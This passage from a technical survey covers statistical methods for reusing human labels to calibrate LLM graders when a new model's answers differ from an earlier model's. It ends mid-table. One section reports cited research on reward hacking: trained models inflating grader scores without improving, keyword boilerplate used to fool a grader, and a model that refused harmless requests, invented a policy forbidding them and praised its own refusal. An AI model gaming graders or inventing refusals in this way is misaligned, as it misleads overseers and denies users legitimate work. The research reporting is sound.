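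Conformal risk control doesn't cover this error rate, because the rate can rise as the grader becomes more cautious. For example, a grader might issue 100 verdicts at one confidence threshold, 8 of them wrong. At a stricter threshold, it might withhold 40 of those verdicts, only one of them wrong. That leaves 7 errors in 60 verdicts, so the error rate rises from 8% to 11.7% even though there are fewer errors.

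Rewriting the ratio as an average still leaves a loss that can rise as the threshold gets stricter. The selective error rate is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the average of the loss $(\text{wrong}-\alpha)\times\text{issued}$ is at most zero, where "wrong" and "issued" are each 1 or 0. Withholding a correct verdict raises that case's loss by $\alpha$. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a general repair, which replaces each case's loss at a threshold with its worst value at that threshold or any stricter one. Here the repair removes all credit for correct verdicts, so the limit of zero allows no errors and the grader ends up referring every case.

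Using the rule anyway can go badly wrong. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, a preprint, explain why. If a team tries many thresholds that are all too lenient, one of them may look safe by luck, and the rule will choose it. They prove that for $m$ candidate thresholds and losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss can exceed the target by no more than

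$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}} .$$

With 100 thresholds, this is 1.8 percentage points for 10,000 labels, 5.6 points for 1,000, and 12.6 points for 200, which exceeds the 10% limit. They also show that no better rate is possible for this rule in general, so a team with a few hundred labels needs a different rule.

### Testing a fixed list of thresholds

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. A team using the method lists thresholds before looking at the labels. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and it may use only the thresholds for which it rejects that hypothesis.

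For a selective error rate, the test is a binomial calculation on the issued verdicts. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the true rate were equal to the limit. With a 10% limit and 95% confidence, at most 7 of 140 verdicts may be wrong. With fewer than 29 verdicts, the test can't succeed even if all are correct.

The more thresholds a team tests, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by chance. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% by the number of thresholds. If the team can guess which thresholds are safest, it can instead test them in a fixed order, usually strictest first, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The team can then end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list is.

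The strictest thresholds leave few verdicts, so a list of thresholds that starts too high fails immediately for lack of data. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold that left fewer than 25 verdicts.

This is a high-probability guarantee, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold that passes the procedure keeps the error rate within the limit. It requires the calibration cases to be independent draws from the distribution where the grader will work, a condition the earlier model's answers don't meet.

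In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) apply selective error control to language-model graders that choose the better of two answers. A verdict is right if it matches the human preference. A cheap model judges first, and if its confidence is below the calibrated threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the case gets no verdict. On a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of user conversations with pairs of chatbots, they report a guarantee of over 80% agreement with humans while judging almost 80% of the cases. GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement there when it had to judge every case. An error limit of 20% is fairly loose, but the share of cases judged is high for a system that uses models as small as Mistral-7B.

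The threshold comes from the same strictest-first procedure, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in the preprint *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. At each threshold they compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate from the binomial distribution, and keep lowering the threshold until the bound exceeds the limit.

Li and colleagues argue that such guarantees depend on errors falling as confidence rises, which stops holding when the grader has to pick from many candidates. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds for Qwen2.5-72B on a set of summaries. The stricter threshold had lower agreement in 14% of pairs with 5 candidates and 34% with 20 (random order would give about 50%). This problem seems to affect usefulness more than validity. By the argument above, testing a fixed list in a fixed order is valid however the error rate changes along the list,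 but if the errors are out of order, the procedure is likely to stop early and leave most cases unjudged. To address this, Li and colleagues first use conformal prediction to make a shortlist, where confidence tracks agreement much better, and then let the grader choose from it or abstain.

To use this procedure for a successor, the team would have to change the binomial test, because errors among weighted labels don't follow a binomial distribution. One option is the random discarding described earlier, since the ordinary test applies to the cases that remain. In the example, this leaves about 30 short passes and 20 long ones. If exactly 50 remain, the test allows only one error, but the example would leave about ten.

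Pairwise grading makes the weights more extreme if both answers come from the successor. When the lengths of the two answers are independent, the weight of a pair is the product of the two answers' weights. The largest weight rises from 2.5 to 6.25, and 200 labelled pairs have an effective sample size of about 82 instead of 128. If one answer comes from the successor and the other from a fixed rival, the weights don't change.

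### Weighting the evidence for each answer

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, ICML 2026) also limits the errors among issued pairwise verdicts. According to the paper, graders tend to favour whichever answer they see first, so the method asks for each verdict twice, once with the answers in each order. It averages the two probabilities and uses the entropy of the average to measure uncertainty. If a grader gives answer A a 90% chance when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%. The entropy is then 0.93 bits out of a possible 1, compared with 0.47 for the first verdict alone, so the method will probably not issue a verdict.

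With a limit of 10%, the error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% across several benchmarks. Badshah and colleagues report that their method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simple baselines under the same limit. Error rates this close to the limit mean the method is only slightly stricter than it needs to be, but they leave little room for a shift, and the guarantee assumes exchangeability. The entropy score could stay the same for a successor. Calibrating the acceptance threshold needs weights because it treats an error on each labelled pair as equally informative about new pairs.

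SCoRE, a selective method from Bai and Jin's 2026 preprint *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, already has such weights. It controls the expected loss from issued verdicts, averaged over all cases, and the average loss per issued verdict in a batch of new cases, counted as zero if the grader issues none. For a pass/fail grader whose passes are final, the first quantity is the false-pass rate.

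SCoRE gives each new answer a number $E\ge 0$ that measures the evidence for trusting the verdict. This number must satisfy $\mathbb{E}[L\,E]\le 1$, where $L$ is the unknown loss, which makes it similar to what statisticians call an e-value. If the grader issues a verdict only when $E\ge 1/\alpha$, its loss on issued verdicts is at most $\alpha L E$, which has expected value at most $\alpha$.

For wrong-or-right losses and a fixed cutoff, the weighted e-value of an answer that clears the cutoff comes to

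$$E=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)+w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)\,L_i+w(x)} ,$$

where $L_i$ is 1 if calibration answer $i$ clears the cutoff and its verdict is wrong. An answer that doesn't clear it gets $E=0$. (SCoRE chooses the cutoff from the data, in a way that keeps the requirement intact.) With the cutoff at the current pass mark, a long answer that passes has $E=202.5/27.5=7.4$. This is one divided by the 13.6% in the table. A 10% limit on the false-pass rate needs $E\ge10$, so the two methods agree that the mark is too low.

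To bound the error rate per issued verdict, SCoRE processes $m$ new answers as a batch. It finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ answers have $E\ge m/(\alpha k)$, and issues verdicts on those answers. Each verdict therefore needs more evidence when fewer are issued. If the grader passes 62.5% of the successor's answers, as in the example, each of them needs $E\ge 16$ for a 10% limit. Answers at the current pass mark would qualify only if the limit were about 22%.

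The batch size affects what this guarantee means. For a batch of one answer, the error rate per issued verdict is the same as the rate over all answers, because a referred case counts as zero. A grader could then refer nine cases in ten, be wrong on every verdict it issues, and still meet a 10% limit. In a large batch, the average is close to the selective error rate, so a team that wants a guarantee about issued verdicts should process many answers together.

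Both SCoRE guarantees hold for any number of labels if the weights are known. When the weights are estimated, Bai and Jin prove the guarantees only in the limit, as the numbers of labels and new answers grow and the estimates converge to the true weights. The theorem doesn't bound how far the error rate can exceed the allowed level with 200 labels. They apply the method to drug screening, hospital stays and radiology reports, which are quite different from a change of graded model.

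### Guarantees for the labels in hand

The guarantees of conformal risk control and SCoRE hold on average over calibration sets, but a team has only one. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026, preprint) strengthens the guarantee for conformal risk control with an argument similar to the earlier one for coverage. The safety margin only has to account for an unlucky calibration set at one pass mark, the lowest whose true false-pass rate is within the limit.

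With 200 unweighted labels and a 10% limit, the marginal rule allows 19 false passes. A guarantee that holds with 95% confidence for the particular calibration set allows only 12, based on the binomial distribution. The example has 16 false passes, so it meets the marginal rule but fails the 95% requirement even for the earlier model.

Hultberg and colleagues go further by keeping the guarantee valid at every moment as labels accumulate, so a team can recompute its pass mark after each one. At 95% confidence, their formula allows five false passes out of 200 and gives no useful pass mark before the 66th label. They also extend the method to a shifted test distribution with known weights, and the safety margin then depends on those weights.

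A short calculation shows how the margin depends on the largest weight, $w_{\max}$. At the critical pass mark, the weighted losses average $\alpha$ on the earlier model's answers and none exceeds $w_{\max}$, so their average square is at most $w_{\max}\alpha$. A standard inequality for sums of non-negative quantities then gives a sufficient margin of

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{2\,w_{\max}\,\alpha\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

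The team picks the lowest pass mark at which $\frac1n\sum_i w(X_i)L_i(\lambda)$ is at most $\alpha-\gamma$. For 200 labels, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, the margin $\gamma$ is 5.5 percentage points if all weights are 1, and 8.7 points if the largest is 2.5. The larger margin leaves 1.3 points, enough for one wrongly passed long answer or four short ones. If the largest weight is above about 3.3, the margin exceeds the limit and no pass mark qualifies. The margin is somewhat larger than necessary, since with equal weights the inequality allows only nine false passes where the binomial calculation allows 12. But the number of labels needed still grows in proportion to the largest weight.

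Cruder inequalities make the number of labels needed grow faster with the largest weight. The preprint *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) bounds the error rate after deployment with a sum of several terms. If the weights are exact and there is no conditional shift, only the sampling term remains. Its basic form is proportional to $w_{\max}/\sqrt n$, so doubling the largest weight requires four times as many labels to keep the term the same size. A sharper version replaces $w_{\max}/\sqrt n$ with $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, which depends on all the weights and is less sensitive to a few extreme ones.

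The same dependence appears when the loss doesn't fall steadily. Aldirawi and colleagues extend their bound to shifted data by weighting the losses. In the example, a weighted loss can reach 2.5, so the excess for 100 thresholds and 200 labels grows from 12.6 to about 31 percentage points. For the selective error rate, it is more practical to discard labels at random and then run a binomial test, but this keeps on average only one in every $w_{\max}$ labels.

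All of these bounds assume that the successor doesn't depend on the calibration labels. If developers trained it on the 200 labelled answers, or chose it because it did well on them, the new cases would no longer be independent of the old ones. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) deals with this kind of feedback, where a model learned from past data affects later data. A team can avoid the problem by keeping the calibration labels out of training and model selection.

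A grader can meet any limit on its selective error rate by referring almost every case to a person, and large weights tend to make it refer more. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) therefore combines the error limit with a minimum share of cases the grader must judge, including under covariate shift.

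## Choosing what the weights are computed from

The weights of 0.625 and 2.5 in the running example come from one feature, the length of the answer. The team could have used the topic, the grader's score or the full text instead, and each choice could give a different threshold from the same 200 labels.

Adding a feature to the weights can correct an error in the estimated false-pass rate. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 14% of the short answers that cite a source and 4% of those that don't. If a tenth of the earlier model's short answers cite a source, its false-pass rate on short answers is the 5% assumed so far. If 40% of the successor's short answers cite a source, its rate on short answers is $0.6\times4\%+0.4\times14\%=8\%$. The successor's overall rate is then 14%, but weighting by length alone still gives 12.5%. Weighting by length and citations together gives 14%, but lowers the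 effective sample size from 128 to 107, because only 16 of the 200 labelled answers are short and cite a source, and each of them now has a weight of 2.5.

Including other features in the description increases the number of labels needed without correcting anything. For example, the successor may use more bullet points. If bullet points affect neither the grader nor the people labelling, including them only makes the weights more uneven.

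To put this generally, let $z$ be a summary of the full case $x$ that includes the grader's result. The weight of a summary is the average weight of the earlier model's full answers that share it, $w(z)=\mathbb{E}_0[w(X)\mid z]$. Averaging evens out the weights, so a summary never has a larger chi-square divergence than the full text. But the distribution of human labels given the summary can change between the models, by

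$$p_1(y\mid z)-p_0(y\mid z)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(w(X),\,h(y\mid X)\,\big|\,z\big)}{w(z)} ,$$

where $h$ is the labelling rule and the covariance runs over the earlier model's answers with summary $z$.

The covariance is zero if the summary records everything that differs between the two models, because $w(X)$ is then constant among answers with the same summary. It is also zero if the summary records everything that affects the human label. The second aim is more realistic, because two models differ in many ways that labellers don't care about. In principle, one could estimate the covariance from the old labels, but this requires the full-text weights, which are usually far too extreme.

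### The ratio of the two models' answer probabilities

When the case is the full prompt and answer, an unchanged labelling rule rules out conditional shift. The distribution of prompts cancels, and the weight is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the answer:

$$w(q,a)=\frac{\pi_1(a\mid q)}{\pi_0(a\mid q)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})} .$$

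Here $a_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word), and $a_{<t}$ is everything before it. To compute the ratio, the team feeds each old answer to both models and records the probability each model assigns to every token, which is called teacher forcing.

Small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. Suppose the earlier model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, and the successor chooses between the same two with probabilities of 55% and 45%. Each token multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9, so the average squared weight grows by a factor of $(1.1^2+0.9^2)/2=1.01$ per token. After 100 tokens it has grown by a factor of 2.7, so 200 labels have an effective sample size of about 74. After 300 tokens the factor is about 20, and the effective sample size is about 10. With a 60/40 split, the factor after 300 tokens is about 130,000,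 and a few labelled answers would have nearly all the total weight.

Real models are less regular than this. Most tokens are nearly certain under both models, and the models differ mainly at a few points where an answer could go several ways. Overlap can also fail completely, because many systems sample only from the most probable tokens and give all others a probability of zero.

In the preprint *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) computed these ratios for answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They compared the earlier model, Llama 3.3 70B, with four alternatives: a copy with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version set up to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano graded every answer and GPT-5 provided the labels, so the results concern agreement with a stronger model, not with people.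 They aimed to estimate the average quality of all five configurations and rank them, which is a different task from building prediction sets but can use the same weights.

The raw ratios were nearly useless. For the three real changes, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the sample, which for 200 labels would be about one answer. Even the identical copy reached only 26%, although all of its weights should have been 1. Landesberg and Narayan suspect errors in the reported probabilities, for example from rounding or from differences in how the hosting service splits text into tokens. Independent errors with a standard deviation of only 0.07 per token would be enough. Over 300 tokens, they give the logarithm of the weight a standard deviation of about 1.2, which cuts the effective sample size to about a quarter.

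Many teams couldn't compute the ratios. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't offer teacher forcing for their chat models.

### Why a high effective sample size didn't help

Landesberg and Narayan also measured how often the earlier model gives answers typical of each alternative. An answer counts as typical if its average log-probability per token is at or above the 10th percentile for the alternative's own answers. Of the earlier model's answers, 80% were typical of the identical copy, 49% of the version with a new system prompt, 26% of the deliberately unhelpful version and 19% of the larger model.

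They then smoothed the weights by making them depend only on the grader's score and rise or fall steadily with it. For the three real changes, this raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%. Yet the resulting estimates put only 47% of the pairs of configurations in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking the unhelpful version last and guessing the order of the rest would have got 70% right.

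Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are. It is highest when every weight is 1, but then the estimate for every new model is the earlier model's average. The smoothed weights had a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.5 around 1, so the estimates based on them probably stayed close to that average. This would also explain why the typical error was small, about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, when Landesberg and Narayan left out the unhelpful version. Estimates that vary little between models can be accurate for models of similar quality and still fail to rank them. In conformal prediction, nearly equal weights would give a threshold close to the earlier model's, however much the successor differs.

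Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error of a weighted estimate:

$$\text{SE}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma\,t_1}{\sqrt{t_0\,n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2_T} .$$

Here $t_1$ is the share of the new model's answers that are typical of that model (0.9 by definition), and $t_0$ is the share of the earlier model's answers that are typical of the new model. $\sigma$ is a lower bound on the label noise among typical answers, and $\chi^2_T$ is the chi-square divergence between the two models within that group.

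For the larger model, $t_0$ is 0.19, so the factor $t_1/\sqrt{t_0}$ is 2.1, and rarely giving the right kind of answer only about doubles the standard error. The total penalties reported for the three real changes are between 24 and 61. If these are the product of the two factors, as the formula suggests, most of the penalty came from uneven weights among the typical answers. Smoothing can bring the spread below this floor, but only by introducing bias.

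A team should therefore compute the effective sample size before it caps or smooths any weights. Landesberg and Narayan also advise against relying on the old answers when fewer than 70% of them are typical of the new model. Only the identical copy reached 70%. They chose this cutoff for about 5,000 answers, so it is probably too lenient for 200.

### Weighting on a summary of the answer

Another method in the same study worked much better. Landesberg and Narayan generated new answers from each configuration, graded them, and used a curve fitted to the earlier model's labels to convert each answer's grader score and length into an expected label. This method ordered 94% of the pairs correctly, but using the raw grader scores alone ordered 91% correctly.

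Although the method uses no weights, it assumes, as weighting on a summary does, that labels relate to the grader's score and the answer's length in the same way for every model. The average prediction agreed with the average of GPT-5's labels for the identical copy, the new system prompt and the larger model, but for the unhelpful version the labels averaged 0.31 lower than predicted. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that using one model's grader calibration for another can even reverse a comparison between them. Conformal prediction also needs more than matching averages, because its threshold depends on the whole distribution of errors.

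An embedding is a compromise between a few features and the full text. It is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights cases by the embeddings of their prompts. Typical embeddings have 384 to 1,024 numbers, and Lin and colleagues warn that the weights can still become extreme. A new case may then outweigh all the calibration cases together, which makes the threshold infinite.

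Their remedy replaces the new case's weight with a fixed value, by default the largest weight in the calibration set. Every new case then has the same threshold, and prediction sets that contain every label become rarer. However, the old labels provide little information about a new case with a larger weight than any calibration case, so a finite threshold can be misleading there. They tested the method on changes of subject in multiple-choice questions, not on graders. For a grader, embeddings of the answers may leave out what matters most, because a correct proof and the same proof with one sign wrong can have almost identical embeddings.

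*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, argues that weighting on the full text suffers from "information overload". Its method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference, converts each case into a structured state $Z$, chosen specifically to explain the grader's errors, and computes the weights from $Z$ alone. The paper proves that this restores the coverage guarantee for cases described by $Z$. In tests on changes of the evaluated model, the response policy and the topic, it reports coverage closer to the target and more stable than that of other calibration methods.

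Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, a preprint from an overlapping group, adapt the method for training a language model. For a grader, their version comes to this:

1. A fixed grader reads each case and fills in the state $Z$, which has few possible values.
2. On some of the labelled cases, fit a predictor $s(Z)$ of the human label that uses only the state.
3. On the other labelled cases, compute the nonconformity score $|s(Z)-Y|$.
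4. Estimate how much more common each state is under the successor, using its unlabelled answers.
5. Find the weighted threshold as usual, and add and subtract it from $s(Z)$ for each new answer.

The interval depends on the answer only through $Z$, so the weighted coverage theorem applies with $z$ in place of $x$. Lee and colleagues assume overlap in $Z$, but they assume only that the distribution of labels given $Z$ stays approximately the same between the two models, so the guarantee is approximate too. A state that explains the grader's errors on the earlier model may also fail to capture new kinds of error that the successor introduces.

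Lee and colleagues used a toy task to test how well old labels remain useful during training. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, learned to pick one of ten words according to a hidden ranking. The calibration scores came from before training, and they re-estimated the weights at every update, capping them at their 95th percentile. With a target of 90%, the intervals covered 93% of the true rewards, and their average width was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

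This is encouraging, but only weak evidence about graders. The task had no language-model grader, and the state consisted of five properties of the chosen word, such as how common it is. The hidden ranking depended mainly on word length, which wasn't one of the five. As the model learned to pick better words, the rewards for a given state probably rose, so the main assumption may have failed. The 93% is also an average over all of training, so the figure could have been lower near the end.

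### When the successor has learned from the calibration labels

In the toy task, the new model learned from intervals built on the calibration labels, so it depended on those labels. The earlier guarantees don't cover this dependence, which the literature calls feedback covariate shift.

It breaks the step of the weighted proof that works out which case is the new one. For case $j$ to be the new one, the successor would have had to learn from the other $n$ cases, including the one that is actually new. The correct weight is therefore

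$$w_j=\frac{\pi_1^{(-j)}(a_j\mid q_j)}{\pi_0(a_j\mid q_j)} ,$$

where $\pi_1^{(-j)}$ is the model that training on the other $n$ cases would have produced. With 200 labels, computing these weights exactly would require 200 extra training runs.

The ordinary ratio can be badly misleading here. Suppose people accepted 150 of the 200 labelled answers, and developers trained the successor on those 150 until each became twice as probable. The 16 false passes are among the 50 rejected answers, so they keep a weight of 1. The weighted false-pass rate falls from 8% to $16/(150\times2+50)=4.6\%$, even if the successor's answers to new prompts are no better than before.

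Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, presented at ICML, also allow the deployed model to depend on the calibration data. They don't certify the successor as it is. They limit how far it may depart from an earlier model that already meets the error limit. For a cap $\beta$, the team deploys the mixture

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid q)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi_1(a\mid q),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid q)\big) .$$

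The mixture approaches the earlier model as the cap shrinks and the successor as it grows. To sample from the mixture, the team can draw an answer from the successor and keep it with probability $\min(1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_1)$, drawing again if it is rejected. Starting from the smallest cap, the method computes the weighted error rate at each value, counting the new case as an error with the largest possible weight, and stops before the rate exceeds the limit.

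For a grader, the loss would be 1 when it passes an answer that a person would fail. In the running example, suppose every short answer has a weight of 0.625 and every long one a weight of 2.5. For caps between those values, the condition for a 10% limit is

$$\frac{8\times0.625+8\beta+\beta}{160\times0.625+40\beta+\beta}\ \le\ 0.1 ,$$

so the largest allowed cap is about 1.02. The deployed mixture then gives long answers 29% of the time instead of 50%. The grader and its pass mark stay the same, and the users get a more cautious version of the successor.

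Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most $\alpha+\max(\alpha,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the intended limit, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case is replaced by another. With $\alpha=0.1$, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most 1.8 percentage points. The theorem requires exact weights that account for every order in which the data could have arrived. Calculating them takes too much computation, so in practice the method treats all past models as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples.

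In their experiments, the method controlled the rate of constraint violations in three regression tasks and in a sequence-design task with a 14-million-parameter language model. Without control, more than 80% of the designed sequences soon became infeasible. Those sequences were 32 tokens long. Longer answers bring back the problem of multiplying ratios. For 300 tokens with the 60/40 split, a typical answer from the successor is about 420 times as probable under the successor as under the earlier model. With a cap of 1, the mixture would accept such an answer about once in 420 tries, so it would keep little of what distinguishes the successor from the earlier model.

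This method has no proven link between its approximate weights and the exact ones, and its guarantee is only marginal. The preprint *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* addresses both gaps. It arranges the probabilities in a table, with a row for each round's model and a column for each observed answer, and rescales the table until every row and column sums to 1. The last row then approximates the exact weights. To choose among candidate models, the preprint adds a safety margin based on the most that the method might underestimate any candidate's error rate. The resulting high-probability guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds.

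Neither method helps much if a team switches models once and trained the successor on its calibration labels. The table uses each model as developers trained it, and when all the old answers come from one model, even the exact version of these weights reduces to the ordinary ones. The memorised answers would still count too much. The team has to keep its calibration labels out of training, which leaves fewer labels to weight. If half of the 200 labels go to training, the effective sample size in the length example falls from 128 to 64.

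## When grader scores and human labels are linked differently for the new model

A successor can adapt to the grader even if the team keeps its calibration labels out of training. Developers often use a grader's scores as the reward during training, so the model learns to write answers that the grader scores highly. Some of those answers are better, but others only contain features that raise the score, and people accept them less often than they accepted earlier answers with the same score.

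### A score of 0.9 from two models

Suppose the grader gives 80 of the 200 labelled answers a score of 0.9 and passes only those. People accepted 76 of the 80 (95%), so the false-pass rate on the earlier model is $4/200=2\%$. Developers then train the successor against a similar grader, and 80% of the successor's answers score 0.9. If people would accept only 85% of these answers, the false-pass rate is $0.8\times15\%=12\%$.

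Weighting on the score misses most of this increase. A score of 0.9 is twice as common under the successor, so each of the four false passes gets a weight of 2 and the estimate is $8/200=4\%$. Adding the new answer's weight, as conformal risk control requires, raises it to 5.0%, still within a 10% limit. The effective sample size of 120 doesn't reveal the problem either.

A change in the link between grader scores and human labels is a conditional shift. The weights correct for changes in how often each score occurs, but the chance of human acceptance at each score still comes from the earlier model.

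A more detailed description can correct the estimate if it includes whatever misleads the grader. Suppose the grader is misled by a closing line claiming that the answer has passed a check. Among answers scoring 0.9, people reject 24% of those with the line and 4% of those without it, whichever model wrote them. The line appears in 5% of the earlier model's 0.9 answers and 55% of the successor's, which gives the 5% and 15% rejection rates above. Once the description includes the line, the only remaining difference between the models is a covariate shift.

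But the repair depends on only four labelled answers that have the line, each now with a weight of 22. If people rejected one of the four, the weighted estimate is 12.4%, close to the truth. But those four labels carry 44% of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls from 120 to about 20. The team also has to know that the line matters. If the successor picked up a trick that the earlier model never used, overlap fails because no old labels cover answers with that trick, so there are none to reweight.

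### Models that learn to exploit graders

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* how badly the link between grader scores and labels can fail. They fine-tuned small graders to imitate the scores of a larger language model, gpt-oss-120b, on a scale from 0 to 9. On answers from a pool of other models, their 14-billion-parameter grader agreed closely with the larger model, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement).

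The small graders then provided the reward for training three other language models. With graders that gave a score without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually got the top score of 9 from their own grader, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger graders delayed this but didn't prevent it. Agreement of 0.88 on other models' answers therefore indicated little about agreement on the answers of a model trained against the grader. A team with labels only from an earlier model likewise can measure its grader's agreement only on another model's answers.

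A second grader can share the first one's weakness, so checking one language model against another may miss it. Graders that reasoned before scoring seemed to work, because the models trained against them also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. But when Liu and colleagues read over a hundred answers from one of these models, they found that it refused harmless requests, invented a policy that forbade them, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same model beat its baseline about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

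The reference in this experiment is a language model, so the falling scores are only indirect evidence about human labels. The training was also extreme, with up to 1,200 steps against a single grader. A successor trained on a mixture of rewards would probably show a smaller shift.

Exploiting a grader doesn't require training the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser rewrote a model's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of keywords that the grader weighted heavily. The score rose although the explanations were no better. For calibration, the same model with a new prompt counts as a successor.

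### Two assumptions about what stays the same

Weighting on the grader's result assumes that $p(\text{label}\mid\text{result})$ is the same for both models. Another way to reuse old labels is to assume instead that $p(\text{result}\mid\text{label})$ is the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes this second assumption and uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests.

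The correction needs two numbers from the labelled answers. Sensitivity, $\text{se}$, is the share of acceptable answers that the grader passes, and specificity, $\text{sp}$, is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. If people would accept a share $\theta$ of the successor's answers, the grader's pass rate on them is

$$r=\theta\,\text{se}+(1-\theta)(1-\text{sp}).$$

The team can measure $r$ without any new labels. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate,

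$$\hat\theta=\frac{r+\text{sp}-1}{\text{se}+\text{sp}-1}.$$

The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often.

Take the team whose grader passed 140 of the 200 labelled answers, 16 of them wrongly, and suppose people accepted 150 of the 200. Then 124 of the 150 acceptable answers passed and 34 of the 50 unacceptable ones failed, so sensitivity is 82.7%, specificity is 68% and $J$ is 0.51. Now suppose the grader passes 80% of the successor's answers, up from 70%. What this means depends entirely on the assumption:

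| What stays the same | Successor's answers that people would accept | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the verdict | 80% | 9.1% |
| The verdict, given the label | 95% | 1.7% |
| Sensitivity and the share of acceptable answers, while specificity falls | 75% | 18% |

The last row describes a successor that has learned to get bad answers past the grader. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that a higher pass rate can only come from better answers, so it gives its most favourable estimate when a successor has exploited the grader. Weighting on the verdict also gives a figure that is too low here, but by less.

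The first two assumptions generally can't both be true. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{label}\mid\text{verdict})\ \propto\ p(\text{verdict}\mid\text{label})\;p(\text{label}),$$

so if the share of acceptable answers changes and the grader's behaviour on good and bad answers doesn't, the meaning of a verdict has to change. The only exception is a grader that never makes mistakes.

Lee and colleagues argue that their assumption is reasonable because teams use the same grader and prompt for both sets of answers. That would be convincing if the successor only made fewer mistakes of the same kind, but a better model may also make subtler mistakes that are harder to catch. Specificity would then fall even though the grader is the same. Lee and colleagues allow for this by letting the grader's behaviour depend on further features such as length, but this brings back the problem of choosing features.

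Their evidence on changed distributions comes from a simulation in which the share of correct answers differed between calibration and test data, while sensitivity and specificity stayed fixed. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was unbiased, but estimators that rely on a stable share of correct answers were biased. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't test whether sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, because the simulation assumes they do. In their tests on real votes from Chatbot Arena, they split calibration and test cases at random, so there was no shift between the two sets.

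A team can also use the Rogan-Gladen assumption for conformal prediction, by applying the version of the weighted theorem in which weights depend on the human label. In the example, accepted answers would get a weight of $0.947/0.75=1.26$ and rejected ones $0.053/0.25=0.21$. The accuracy of these weights depends on the estimate of $\theta$, which has a standard error of about 6 percentage points here even with unlimited unlabelled answers. The method also requires that the whole distribution of the grader's scores not change between the two models, both among accepted answers and among rejected ones.

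Unlabelled answers can sometimes refute the assumption. If sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the pass rate can't exceed the sensitivity, so a pass rate of 90% would imply that people accept 114% of the successor's answers. A pass rate of 80% is possible under every row of the table, so it doesn't rule any of them out.

### The same grader on two models

Fiedler measured how much a grader's sensitivity and specificity differ between the models it grades. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each answer's reasoning with the final choice removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The labels came from the answer key, not from people.

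Fiedler treated Qwen as the earlier model and Gemma 3 as the new model, with no labels. Fiedler estimated the grader's sensitivity and specificity from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used those estimates in the Rogan-Gladen correction for both models on the rest. The last two columns show Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's. The true difference was +0.003 in mathematics and +0.048 in biology.

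| Subject and grader | $J$ on Qwen 2.5 | $J$ on Gemma 3 | Difference from raw verdicts | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
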